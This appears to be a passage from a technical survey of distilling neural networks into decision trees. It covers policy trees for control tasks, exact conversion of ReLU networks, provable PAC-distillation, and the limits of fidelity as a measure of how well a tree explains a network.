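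The tree could mislead as an explanation of the network, because the network relies mainly on how heavily the lines are loaded, whereas the tree relies mainly on how the grid is currently connected. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that operators may find the tree's tests easier to check, but warn that its rules may fail when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. In one episode that the tree completed, it briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds did not formally verify the tree, and they recommend adding separate safety checks before anyone uses it.

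### Drones that send each other messages

When several agents act together, one agent's errors also change the situations that the others face. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to teams by growing all the agents' trees together, one level at a time. While growing one tree, the method predicts what the other agents will do and drops training examples that too few of the trees are likely to get right. With a maximum depth of six, the jointly grown trees coordinated better than trees extracted separately.

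In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used much larger trees to verify a team's behaviour. In their main simulation, five drones try to catch three targets on a 20 × 20 grid, and they send each other one of 128 possible messages. Farooq and Iqbal trained a CART tree for each drone on 100,000 of the network's decisions. At depth 15, a tree had about 1,800 inner nodes and agreed with the network on 97.9% of new examples.

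This agreement was only 78.2% when the inputs were the 14 raw numbers that each drone observes. The rest of the agreement came from features that Farooq and Iqbal designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received from neighbours.

They translated the trees into a form that PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic systems, can analyse. Of 18 required properties, 16 held, including all five about safety. Farooq and Iqbal then ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes to see whether the results carried over:

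| Property | Required | Computed from the trees | Measured for the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone leaves the area | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team catches at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team catches all three in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

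The simulations were necessary because the agreement between the tree and the network was too low to give a useful bound on the network's collision risk. Farooq and Iqbal show that if the two disagree on a share ε of states, the network's risk over H steps is at most the tree's risk plus Hε. With a tree risk of 0.003, 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Agreement would have to be at least 99.9965% to prove in this way that the network's collision risk is below 1%.

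The actual difference was small partly because only 7% of the disagreements occurred in states where another drone was close enough for a collision to be likely soon. A larger share, 68%, occurred in crowded areas more generally. Where the disagreements occurred probably also explains why the catch rates differed more than the collision rates.

Even the figures for the trees are estimates. Checking all five drones at once would take too much computation, so PRISM analyses them in pairs and represents the others by statistics from simulated episodes. To allow for the tree's errors, the model also assumes that a drone sometimes takes a random action instead of the one at its leaf. Farooq and Iqbal say they do not claim a strict guarantee. Their results are therefore weaker than the toy Pong proof, but the task is more realistic.

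### Pruning by replaying the policy

A policy tree that is too large to read can be pruned, usually by limiting its depth or removing splits that barely improve the purity of the groups. The method in Ringer and Tokic (2026), *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, instead runs the policy and counts how often it visits each node. It then removes a batch of the least visited nodes, runs the pruned policy and measures its reward. If the reward has dropped too far, the method restores the nodes and repeats the test with half the batch, until it has isolated the nodes whose removal causes the drop.

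Measuring the reward is essential because a rarely visited node can be critical. For example, a branch that catches a falling pole may handle only one state in a thousand. VIPER weights states for the same reason, but it requires the teacher's Q-values, while Ringer and Tokic's method only requires running the tree.

They started from trees with up to 1,024 leaves on ten standard tasks, and their method did better than the usual kinds of pruning on most of them. The gains can be large. On a version of lunar lander with continuous actions, selected steps of the pruning gave these results:

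| Leaves | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The 32-leaf tree kept 87% of the original tree's reward with 3% of its leaves, and did much better than the 116-leaf tree it was derived from. The rewards vary so much that some of these differences may be chance, so a user should test the chosen tree again on new episodes. On cart-pole, the method cut the tree to six leaves without losing performance. Bastani and colleagues needed only two leaves for their version of the task, which suggests that pruning a large tree does not always find the smallest one.

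Pruning also cannot recover performance lost in distillation. On half-cheetah, the unpruned tree scored 5,023 and its teacher 8,898. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the tree scored 1,815 and its teacher 3,917.

### A language model as the teacher

In the studies so far, the tree learned from a finished network before being put to work. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) let a tree learn from a language model while controlling a simulated warehouse robot. The robot's conventional controller can get stuck, for example behind pallets missing from its map. Every two seconds, a supervisor decides whether to intervene, for instance by planning a new route, waiting or calling a person.

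The system uses a rule from the tree if the rule covers the situation and a language model (GPT-6 Luna) has confirmed it in at least two episodes. Otherwise, the system queries the language model and turns the answer into a rule. A rule starts with only a few conditions, and the tree adds more when the language model gives a different answer in a situation that the rule covers. As in DAgger, the teacher labels the states that the learner reaches.

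The tree may copy the language model's mistakes. Ceder and colleagues reduce this risk by replaying each episode in the simulator with one intervention removed. The intervention was needed if the robot now fails or arrives clearly later, and unnecessary or harmful if the robot does as well or better. The system stops applying a rule that has ten such results and almost no needed interventions, and asks the language model again instead.

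The language model first advised waiting whenever a pedestrian was in the way. This seemed to work, since most pedestrians walk on and the robot then continues. But the replays showed that the robot would usually have done as well or better without waiting, and the system dropped the rule after six episodes. Without replays, the tree kept the rule, and the robot lost time on layouts where the obstacle never moved.

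After 200 training layouts, Ceder and colleagues tested the tree without the language model on 20 new layouts where the controller alone always failed. A correct result meant reaching the goal, or calling a person if there was no way through.

| Supervisor | Correct results out of 20 | Language-model calls per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | 18 | 0 |
| Language model, every time | 16.3 | 24.6 |
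| Trained tree | 18.3 | 0 |

The tree did slightly better than its teacher, although with 20 layouts and three runs the difference is small. Its clearest advantages are speed and fewer calls to the language model. It responds in about 6 microseconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for the language model. During training, calls fell from 1.8 per episode in the first 25 layouts to 0.1 in the last 25.

The tree's inputs are 13 predefined features, such as "stopped for at least 4 seconds", and most of the thresholds come from the same failure tests that the hand-written rules use. The language model sometimes proposed rules that the system had already dropped. By the end, only 41% of the tree's interventions were classed as needed in the replays, compared with 67% for the hand-written rules.

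### Where policy trees fail

All these trees received meaningful inputs, such as positions, speeds, line loads or messages. A test on a single pixel means little even for a still image, and it means even less for a game, where the pixels that show the ball change whenever it moves. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes VIPER as limited to settings with few inputs.

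One way around this is to process the image with a network first. *ReShap* (2026) trains trees for Atari games on 16 features computed by a convolutional network. As in a Neural-Backed Decision Tree, the reader then does not know what the features measure. The displayed trees have a depth of three, but the reported fidelity and reward are for the full trees. For some teachers that always took the same action, the tree was a single leaf, so high fidelity was trivial.

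Continuous actions cause a different problem, because an ordinary leaf holds one fixed action. A robot may need to increase the force on a joint smoothly as it tilts, but the tree can only approximate this in steps, using many leaves. Half-cheetah has six such forces to control at once. This helps explain why Ringer and Tokic's tree, with at most 1,024 leaves, earned 56% of its teacher's reward, while Bastani and colleagues' tree, with about 4,900 leaves, earned 96%. The teachers also differed, so size may not be the only cause.

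*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed action in each leaf with a linear formula, uses oblique splits, and then merges neighbouring leaves that can share a formula. On mountain car, where a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley, two rules were enough to match the network. Across nine tasks, the models were usually much smaller than ordinary trees trained with DAgger and earned as much reward or more, while the ordinary trees sometimes earned less than 75% of the network's reward. A closer match to the network's actions did not always bring a higher reward, because small deviations can add up over an episode. Language models, not people, judged how readable the rules were, so it remains uncertain whether readers find a few weighted sums easier than many simple tests.

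Some teachers are too complicated for any small tree to copy well, even with simple inputs and few actions. In *DiPRL* (2026), VIPER's trees matched the teacher on cart-pole but scored only 164 on lunar lander, where the teacher scored 283. On DoorKey, where an agent has to find a key and open a door, the trees scored 0.55 and the teacher scored 0.97. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) explains that imitation can waste a small tree's capacity on reproducing a complex policy. A simpler policy might score nearly as well and fit in the tree, but the teacher provides no examples of it. Methods that search for a good tree without a teacher can find such policies, and one clearly outperformed VIPER when the trees had to be small.

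## Exact conversion and provable distillation

Farooq and Iqbal's trees disagreed with their drone networks on about 2% of decisions, so proofs about the trees could not strictly bound the networks' behavior. For many networks, exact conversion removes this disagreement by producing a tree that gives the same output as the network for every input. But the resulting tree has too many leaves, or tests too complicated, for anyone to read.

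Other theoretical work studies networks that have in effect learned a small decision tree. Under one assumption about the hidden units, an algorithm can provably recover that tree in reasonable time.

### Switching units on and off

Exact conversion works for networks whose hidden units use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) activation, relu(z) = max(0, z). A unit is on and outputs z when its input z is positive. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once we know which units are on, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

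Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The root of the equivalent tree tests whether the first unit is on, and both branches then test the second unit.

| x₁ − x₂ > 0? | x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0? | Output at the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | x₁ − x₂ |
| No | Yes | 1 − x₁ − x₂ |
| Yes | Yes | 1 − 2x₂ |

For the input (0.9, 0.3), both units are on. The leaf gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the network gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The tree has hard, oblique splits, but its leaves hold formulas instead of fixed answers.

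A second hidden layer adds tests that depend on the branch. Suppose it has one unit, relu(y − 0.2), which is on when y > 0.2. Since y has a different formula at each of the four leaves, the tree needs a different test below each. Below the last leaf the test is 1 − 2x₂ > 0.2, or x₂ < 0.4. Below the first it is 0 > 0.2, which no input passes. Below the third it is 1 − x₁ − x₂ > 0.2, which also always fails because every input that reaches that leaf has x₁ + x₂ > 1. So only six of the eight possible leaves are reachable.

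Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, writes the general case as a product of matrices. Leaving out the constants, the output of a network with L layers is

W_L A_{L−1} W_{L−1} … A_1 W_1 x,

where W_l holds the weights of layer l, and A_l is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit in that layer that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Each path through the tree fixes the matrices A_l, and multiplying everything out gives the formula at the leaf. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, had already published a conversion for ordinary ReLU classifiers. Aytekin extended the argument to convolutional and recurrent networks.

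Aytekin claims in the abstract that the result holds for any activation function, but this is true only formally. A smooth function such as the sigmoid has no straight pieces, so even a single unit would need infinitely many branches. The finite result doesn't cover transformers either, because their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input.

### Patterns and regions

Each extra unit doubles the number of possible on/off patterns. Twenty units allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns, and a first layer of 64 units already allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

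But most of these patterns may be impossible. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches along a line in the plane. A new line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the kth line adds at most k regions. Twenty lines therefore cut the plane into at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions, and a converter that removes the empty branches needs at most 211 leaves.

The saving shrinks as the number of inputs grows. In general, n units and d inputs give at most

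C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from n. For 20 units and ten inputs, that is 616,666. With 20 or more inputs, all 1,048,576 patterns can occur.

A tiny network can still produce a readable tree. Aytekin trained one with a single input and four hidden units to compute y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its units used a "leaky" ReLU, which passes on 30% of a negative value instead of zero. Removing contradictory branches cut the tree from 16 leaves to five:

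| Range of x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

In this example, the tree reveals faults in the network's approximation of the square function. Aytekin points out that the pieces are not symmetric around zero, although the square function is, and that the network loses accuracy in the two unbounded regions. At x = 10 the formula gives about 32 instead of 100, and at x = 0.11 it gives about −0.23, even though a square cannot be negative. The tree took about 2 multiplications or additions per input, compared with 16 for the network.

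Networks can also represent trees. According to Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, M neurons are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2^M leaves, because the network reuses the same parameters in many branches. A small network can therefore represent a very large tree, which helps explain why writing out the tree takes so much computation.

### Parity: small network, huge axis-aligned tree

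With continuous inputs, an axis-aligned tree can only approximate a slanted boundary. If all the inputs are binary, an exact tree always exists, but it can be huge.

The parity of 20 bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Writing s for the sum of the bits, a network with one hidden layer can compute it as

y = relu(s) − 2relu(s − 1) + 2relu(s − 2) − … − 2relu(s − 19).

As s increases, y repeatedly rises to 1 and falls back to 0. The network has 20 hidden units and about 440 weights and constants.

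If a path in an axis-aligned tree skips one of the 20 bits, flipping that bit changes the parity but not the leaf, so the leaf is right for exactly half of the inputs that reach it. A correct tree must therefore test all 20 bits on every path, which takes 2²⁰ leaves. Any tree of depth 19 or less skips at least one bit on every path, so its fidelity on uniformly random inputs is exactly 50%. CART would find no useful first split, because splitting on any single bit produces two evenly mixed groups.

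An oblique tree for the same network is small because all 20 units compare the same sum s with different thresholds. Only 21 on/off patterns occur, and five tests on s are enough to identify the pattern for any input. The size of a tree can depend far more on which tests we allow than on how many units the network has.

### Measured sizes and speeds

Nguyen and colleagues applied their converter, EC-DT, to small networks with two hidden layers of five units. They compared it with C5, a successor to C4.5, which they used to grow axis-aligned trees from the networks' outputs. EC-DT had 100% fidelity on every data set. The figures below are averages over many networks, and the last row is a control task in which a simulated dog drives sheep.

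| Data set | C5 fidelity | C5 leaves | C5 tests per leaf | EC-DT leaves | EC-DT tests per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room occupancy | 99.95% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 11 |
| Wine | 94.5% | 4.5 | 1.7 | 27.4 | 10 |
| Balance | 84.6% | 19.0 | 2.9 | 20.4 | 10 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 84.9% | 86.4 | 6.7 | 109.9 | 11 |
| Sheepdog | 92.7% | 1,098 | 5.3 | 282 | 9 |

The exact trees have far fewer leaves than the 1,024 that ten units would allow, but their paths are hard to read. The wine data has 13 features, so a path with ten oblique tests contains about 130 weights. On room occupancy, exact conversion raises fidelity by only 0.05 percentage points, but it replaces two or three leaves with about one simple test each with 13 or 14 leaves with eleven weighted sums each. That is too small a gain to justify the loss of readability. The exact tree compares better on the sheepdog task, where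 C5 needed almost four times as many leaves and still disagreed with the network on 7% of states.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried a compromise called Extended C-Net, which grows a C5 tree on the activations of the last hidden layer and translates each test back into a weighted sum of the inputs. On the balance data, it reached 97.5% fidelity with 9.2 leaves, fewer than either of the other methods, but each path still contained about seven tests.

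EC-DT quickly becomes unusable as networks grow because it builds branches before checking whether any input can reach them. RENTT, which Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, first runs the training data through the network and then builds only the branches that at least one example reaches. They estimate from fitted curves that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes with RENTT and about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years with EC-DT. RENTT would still need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory.

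This speed comes with a weaker sense of "exact". RENTT's tree has at most one leaf per training example, and a new input with an unseen on/off pattern has no leaf until the algorithm adds a branch for it. The tree therefore matches the network on the training data but can't support proofs about all possible inputs.

Monke and colleagues also worked out the conversion for pooling layers and other piecewise-linear activation functions, and in more detail for convolutional and recurrent networks. The tree for a recurrent network has one level for every unit at every time step, so a network with ten units needs 1,000 levels for a 100-step sequence.

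### Uses for an exact tree that nobody can read

An equivalent tree can be used to verify the network, because a proof about the tree also holds for the network, which can then stay in use. This is not true of VIPER's trees, which only approximate the network.

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, built such trees for controllers that choose among a few actions. The paper calls them soft decision trees, but each input follows a single path, so they are hard trees in the sense used here. At each node, the algorithm solves small linear programs (optimisation problems with linear constraints) to check whether a unit can be on for some inputs that reach the node and off for others, and it splits on the unit only if so. When no units are left to split on, it adds tests that compare the actions' scores until,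 within each leaf, one action scores best for every input.

The size of the tree is provably polynomial in the width of the hidden layers if the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers are fixed. This condition matters because the number of inputs is an exponent in the bound. For one hidden layer, doubling the width multiplies the bound by 4 for mountain car, which has two inputs, by 16 for cart-pole, which has four, and by 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 784-pixel image.

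Chang and colleagues converted each of their controllers to an equivalent tree in less than a minute. In one test, they tried to verify that a mountain-car controller with a single hidden unit always reaches the top of the hill, checking the whole journey at once. Within a 60,000-second limit, they could check 38 steps using the network and 64 using the tree. On cart-pole, neither version got past ten steps. The tree made verification up to 21 times faster on mountain car, which has two inputs, but only twice as fast on cart-pole, which has four.

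An exact conversion is equivalent to the original network only in perfect arithmetic. Monke and colleagues found the outputs equal up to the computer's precision, so an input very close to a boundary could fall on different sides of it in the network and the tree.

An exact tree can also explain individual predictions, since the formula at a leaf describes precisely how the network responds to small changes in the input. Monke and colleagues turned these formulas into importance scores for each feature, which they call "ground truth" explanations. They found that LIME, SHAP and other common methods gave different scores. They acknowledge that a different score isn't always wrong, because people can mean different things by importance.

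The formula can also mislead outside its region. In the first example, the input (0.9, 0.3) falls in the leaf 1 − 2x₂, where x₁ has no effect. Lowering x₁ from 0.9 to 0.7 leaves the output at 0.4, but lowering it to 0.4 cuts the output to 0.1 because the second unit switches off on the way. One can also get the formula without the tree, by running the network once to see which units are on and then multiplying the matrices.

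The perfect fidelity of an exact conversion does little to help someone understand the network as a whole, because a tree of a million weighted sums is the same computation written at greater length.

### Networks that have already learned a small tree

Boix-Adserà starts from a more favourable case, in which the network already computes a small axis-aligned tree over binary features, though the tree isn't apparent from its weights. Given those weights and random unlabeled inputs, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a tree that agrees with the network on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. Boix-Adserà calls this PAC-distillation, after "probably approximately correct" learning.

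TREPAN queried the network only for its outputs, which is enough for some functions. If a function depends on just 5 of 100 input bits, learning it from noisy examples is thought to take on the order of 100⁵, or ten billion, operations. Learning it by querying the network takes far fewer, because well-chosen queries quickly identify the five bits, leaving only 32 combinations of their values to check.

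Trees are harder. The table gives the best running times known in 2024 for a tree with s nodes, depth r and d features.

| What the algorithm uses | Running time |
|---|---|
| Random labeled examples | d^O(log s), and the tree found may be much larger than s |
| Queries, uniformly random inputs | About d² × s^O(log log s) |
| Queries, any distribution of inputs | NP-hard, so probably no polynomial-time algorithm |
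| Hidden activations, uniformly random inputs | Polynomial in d and s |
| Hidden activations, any distribution of inputs | Polynomial in d, s and 2^r |

The last two rows are Boix-Adserà's results, and they hold only under an assumption about the activations.

### The linear representation assumption

Let φ(x) be the list of all the network's hidden activations for an input x. Every node of the hidden tree has a path from the root, which is a set S of conditions such as "no existing loan" and "high balance". Let AND_S(x) be 1 if x meets all the conditions in S and 0 otherwise, so that it marks the inputs that reach the node. The assumption is that for every node there is a list of weights w_S with

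w_S · φ(x) = AND_S(x) for all x, and ‖w_S‖ ≤ τ,

where ‖w_S‖ is the length of the weight vector. In the bank example, one weighted sum of the activations would equal 1 for applicants with no loan and 0 for everyone else, another would pick out those with no loan and a high balance, and so on down to each leaf.

The limit τ on the weights keeps the search manageable. Boix-Adserà proves that at most 2^(3k+4) τ²B² combinations of k conditions can pass even an approximate version of this test, where B is the greatest length of φ(x). This bound does not depend on the number of features, so the algorithm can discard nearly all wrong candidates even when there are many features.

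### Probing for paths, then assembling the tree

The algorithm first collects possible paths:

1. Start with the empty path, which every input satisfies.
2. Extend each surviving path by one condition in every possible way. With 100 features, the first round gives 200 candidates, since each bit can be 1 or 0.
3. Probe each candidate by fitting a weighted sum of the activations to AND_S on random inputs. Keep the candidate if small weights give a small error.
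4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the paths reach the maximum depth.

The permitted error has to shrink as the paths get longer. A random input meets i conditions with probability 2^(−i), so a useless probe that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of only 2^(−i). The algorithm sets its error threshold at 2^(−i)/8.

The second phase joins the paths into a tree. If f(x) is the network's output, the algorithm estimates for each path

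v_S = E[AND_S(x) × (2f(x) − 1)],

which is the share of all inputs that follow the path and get the output 1, minus the share that follow it and get 0. A leaf at the end of the path should output 1 if v_S is positive and 0 if it is negative. With these labels, adding up |v_S| over all the leaves gives 2 × fidelity − 1.

Suppose a tree has three leaves. Half of all inputs reach the first, and the network outputs 1 for all of them, so v is 0.50. A quarter reach the second, where the network outputs 0 for 20% of all inputs and 1 for 5%, so v is −0.15. The remaining quarter reach the third, and the network outputs 1 for all of them, so v is 0.25. The absolute values of v add up to 0.90, so the tree's fidelity is 95%.

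The algorithm finds the tree with the highest total by dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems and reuses the answers. For each path and each number of nodes, it finds the best subtree to place at the end of that path. That subtree is either a leaf or a split into two longer paths, with the remaining nodes divided optimally between them. Unlike CART, this method compares all the trees that the collected paths allow.

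### What the theorem guarantees

If the network computes a tree and satisfies the assumption, the algorithm achieves any chosen ε and δ. Its running time is polynomial in the number of features, the number of hidden units, the size of the tree, 1/ε, log(1/δ), τ, B and 2^r. This guarantee is stronger than the convergence result of Bastani and colleagues, which ensures agreement only with the tree a greedy algorithm would find.

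The factor 2^r matters little if the tree is balanced, because 2^r is then roughly the number of leaves. It is a problem if the tree is a long chain, because a tree of depth 30 can have as few as 31 leaves, while 2³⁰ is about a billion.

For uniformly random inputs, the factor disappears because few inputs reach the deep nodes. Only one input in 4,096 follows any given path of 12 conditions. If a tree has 32 leaves, cutting off everything below depth 12 changes its output on at most 32/4,096, or 0.8%, of inputs, so the algorithm can stop at that depth. Boix-Adserà leaves open whether a better method could avoid the factor for other distributions.

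None of this helps with parity, because the running time depends on the size of the tree, and the smallest tree for 20-bit parity has over two million nodes.

The theorem also covers only networks that compute a tree exactly, and a network trained on photographs or medical records almost certainly doesn't. For such a network, the second phase would still find the best tree it could build from the collected paths, but there would be no guarantee that the first phase had collected the right paths.

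### Recovering random trees

To test the assumption, Boix-Adserà generated random trees on 100 bits, five for each depth from 2 to 5, and trained a deep network on each. The algorithm then had to recover each tree from its network. In each round, it kept the k candidates with the lowest probe error instead of using the theoretical threshold.

| Depth | k | Probes | Share of all possible probes | Agreement for the five trees |
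|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 4,090 | 0.3% | 87–100% |
| 3 | 50 | 18,341 | 1.4% | 100% for all |
| 4 | 10 | 6,023 | 0.009% | 74–88% |
| 4 | 200 | 93,519 | 0.15% | 100% for all |
| 5 | 10 | 7,930 | 0.0003% | 69–81% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 539,362 | 0.02% | 97–100% |

At depth 5 there are about 2.5 billion possible combinations of conditions. The algorithm probed about one in 4,600 of them and recovered four of the five trees to within rounding, so the probe errors almost certainly carried information about the true paths. However, these networks had learned from trees, and the depth-5 networks had a million training examples each.

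### Extending the method to graph algorithms

*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) applies the same approach to problems on graphs, which consist of points joined by edges. It covers algorithms that store one bit at each point and update it over several rounds according to the neighbours' bits. For example, an algorithm can test whether two points are connected by marking the first and spreading the mark to neighbours in every round. The update rule is a small decision tree, although the whole computation may not be a small tree.

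Le and Weber prove this for the problem of deciding whether a path of at most two edges joins two given points in a graph. In a graph with n points, a leaf labelled "no" must rule out a path through each of the other n−2 points. Either of a path's two edges could be the missing one, so there are 2^(n−2) combinations that need separate leaves. With 22 points, an ordinary tree needs at least 2^20 leaves, as many as it needs for 20-bit parity.

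The algorithm therefore distills the network into a graph neural network, which has the repeated rounds built in, and uses trees only for the update rules. The assumption becomes that, for each path in a rule, the activations linearly encode the result of running all the rounds with that path alone as the rule.

The guarantee is narrow. The running time is polynomial in s^n and 2^(nrl), where n is the number of points, r is the depth of the rules and l is the number of rounds. Le and Weber say the algorithm is efficient only for a fixed number of points, a constant number of rounds and shallow rules. Their experiments use six points, six rounds and rules of depth 2 to 5. Even with the shallowest rules, 2^(nrl) is 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, so they had to use shortcuts that the theorem doesn't cover.

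| Depth of rules | Network's accuracy | Probe error, unlimited weights | Probe error, small weights | Accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.21 | 1.94 | 74–76% |
| 3 | 100% | 0.33 | 1.27 | 90–91% |
| 4 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.47 | 63–68% |
| 5 | 78–79% | 0.06 | 0.22 | 66–69% |

These results give the assumption little support. The probes' target is either 0 or 1, so if the errors are mean squared errors, always predicting 0.5 would give an error of 0.25. The unlimited probes are barely better than that at depth 2 and worse at depth 3. The errors at depths 4 and 5 may only be lower because longer conditions are rarely met, so always predicting 0 would give a low error.

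In the column for small weights, the reported errors reach 1.94, even though setting every weight to zero would satisfy the limit and give an error of at most 1. Training probably failed to find the best probe, and if so, we can't tell from the test whether a good one exists.

At depth 2, one run probed every candidate and still reached only 76%. Its loss must come from the later steps, which keep a limited number of paths for each point and estimate a tree's quality from samples.

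### Evidence from networks trained on real data

Linear representation in general has much broader support. Boix-Adserà cites dozens of studies in which a weighted sum of activations recovers some high-level feature of the input, and Le and Weber give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language models. Such studies usually test concepts that a researcher has chosen in advance, whereas the theorem requires an exact linear code with small weights for every path of a tree that is not yet known. Both papers test this stronger condition only on randomly generated tasks, and Boix-Adserà leaves more realistic ones to future work.

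A bank could still convert its credit network's inputs to bits, run the algorithm on the network, and measure the tree's fidelity on new applicants. High fidelity would be useful whether or not the assumption held exactly. Low fidelity would be harder to interpret, because the network might not compute a small tree, or it might compute one but encode the paths in a form that linear probes can't detect.

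## What a fidelity score does not show

A high fidelity score shows only that a tree agrees with its teacher on a particular set of inputs. Even a very high score does not guarantee that the tree captures what makes the network accurate, or that the network relies on the features the tree tests, though people usually want to draw conclusions like these. Extra tests that take little effort can catch many of these errors if one has realistic inputs and can still query the network.

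### Agreement with the network and accuracy on the task

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examined surrogates for networks that predict a number. The surrogates were linear models, not trees. Eshbaugh's measure of fidelity, the linearity score, is

λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

where f is the network and g is the linear model that best matches its outputs. This is R², which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also used to measure fidelity. A score of 0 means that g does no better than always giving the network's average output.

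One of the networks predicted people's medical insurance costs:

| Model | R² on the network's outputs | R² on the true costs |
|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the true costs | – | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's outputs | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The surrogate matches the network closely but predicts costs worse than a linear model trained without the network. The network outperforms that linear model by only 0.09, so the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate misses could account for its entire gain from being nonlinear.

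That would explain why the surrogate is no better than the ordinary linear model, but not why it is worse. If both are least-squares fits to the same data, the surrogate can be worse only if the network's own errors follow a linear pattern, such as underestimating costs more and more with age. The network leaves 0.13 of the variation unexplained, and this pattern would have to account for 0.11 of that 0.13. A simple correction would remove it. Either the network had a large avoidable bias, or Eshbaugh did not fit and score all the models on the same data. A better network might have produced a much better surrogate.

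Fidelity and accuracy also differ for trees, but the poor result for linear models may not carry over. A linear model has few coefficients to estimate, so it gains little from extra examples labeled by a teacher. A tree can gain more, as TREPAN's results suggest. A surrogate tree still needs a separate score on the task, just as policy trees do, since a policy tree that agrees more with its teacher can earn less reward. The natural comparison is a tree of the same size trained directly on the data.

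A surrogate can be less accurate than the network within the range of the training data and more accurate outside it, even when its fidelity is the same in both. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, and then tested it on the lowest and highest tenths. The linearity score, which measures the fidelity of a linear surrogate, was about 0.65 in both the middle and the highest tenth. But the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle and 0.086 smaller in the highest tenth. In the lowest tenth, fidelity fell to 0.29. A tree might behave differently at the extremes, because its output stays constant beyond its last threshold while a linear model's keeps rising or falling.

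### Fidelity on the wrong inputs

An auditor may not have a network's training data, often for privacy reasons, and then has to guess which inputs to query the network on. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) tested how much this affects fidelity on eight data sets, mostly from banking and medicine. They queried each network on 10,000 generated inputs, trained either a CART tree or a soft tree like Frosst and Hinton's on its outputs, and measured the tree's fidelity on real test data.

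Marton and colleagues compared these trees with those from their own method, the Interpretation Net (I-Net), which needs no queries. An I-Net is a second network that takes the first network's weights as input and outputs a tree. For a standard tree, it outputs a feature and a threshold for each node and a class probability for each leaf. To train the I-Net, they generated many artificial data sets, trained a network on each, and adjusted the I-Net until each tree agreed with its corresponding network on the network's training data.

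| Source of the tree | Mean fidelity, standard tree | Mean fidelity, soft tree |
|---|---|---|
| I-Net | 86.2% | 92.1% |
| Queries from a mix of distributions | 73.2% | 76.1% |
| Queries from a uniform distribution | 72.8% | 82.8% |
| Queries from a normal distribution | 59.7% | 51.3% |

Fidelity can depend heavily on the choice of queries. For one breast cancer network, standard trees averaged 83.6% fidelity with mixed queries and 31.9% with normally distributed ones. Using more than 10,000 queries did not help.

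An auditor who can measure fidelity only on generated queries may not notice that a tree fails on real data. One tree agreed with a neural network that predicts credit-card default on 82.7% of the generated queries but on only 25.3% of real customers. Its first test was whether an earlier payment had exceeded 373,000, which was true of only 6 of the 30,000 customers. The tree predicted that all but 7 of the 30,000 would default.

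The I-Net's tree for the same network had a fidelity of 75.8%, only about one point higher than always predicting "no default" would give. The other tree predicted default for almost everyone and matched the network 25.3% of the time, so the network must predict default for about a quarter of customers. Always predicting "no default" would therefore match it about 74.7% of the time. The I-Net's tree does have a sensible main test, which is whether the customer's last payment was at least three months late.

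Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes a score that includes such a comparison:

skill = 1 − D(g) / D(r),

where D(g) is the surrogate's disagreement with its teacher and D(r) is that of a simple reference, such as a constant prediction. Burger measures disagreement by the squared difference between probabilities. With error rates instead, the I-Net's tree has a skill of 1 − 24.2/25.3, or about 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

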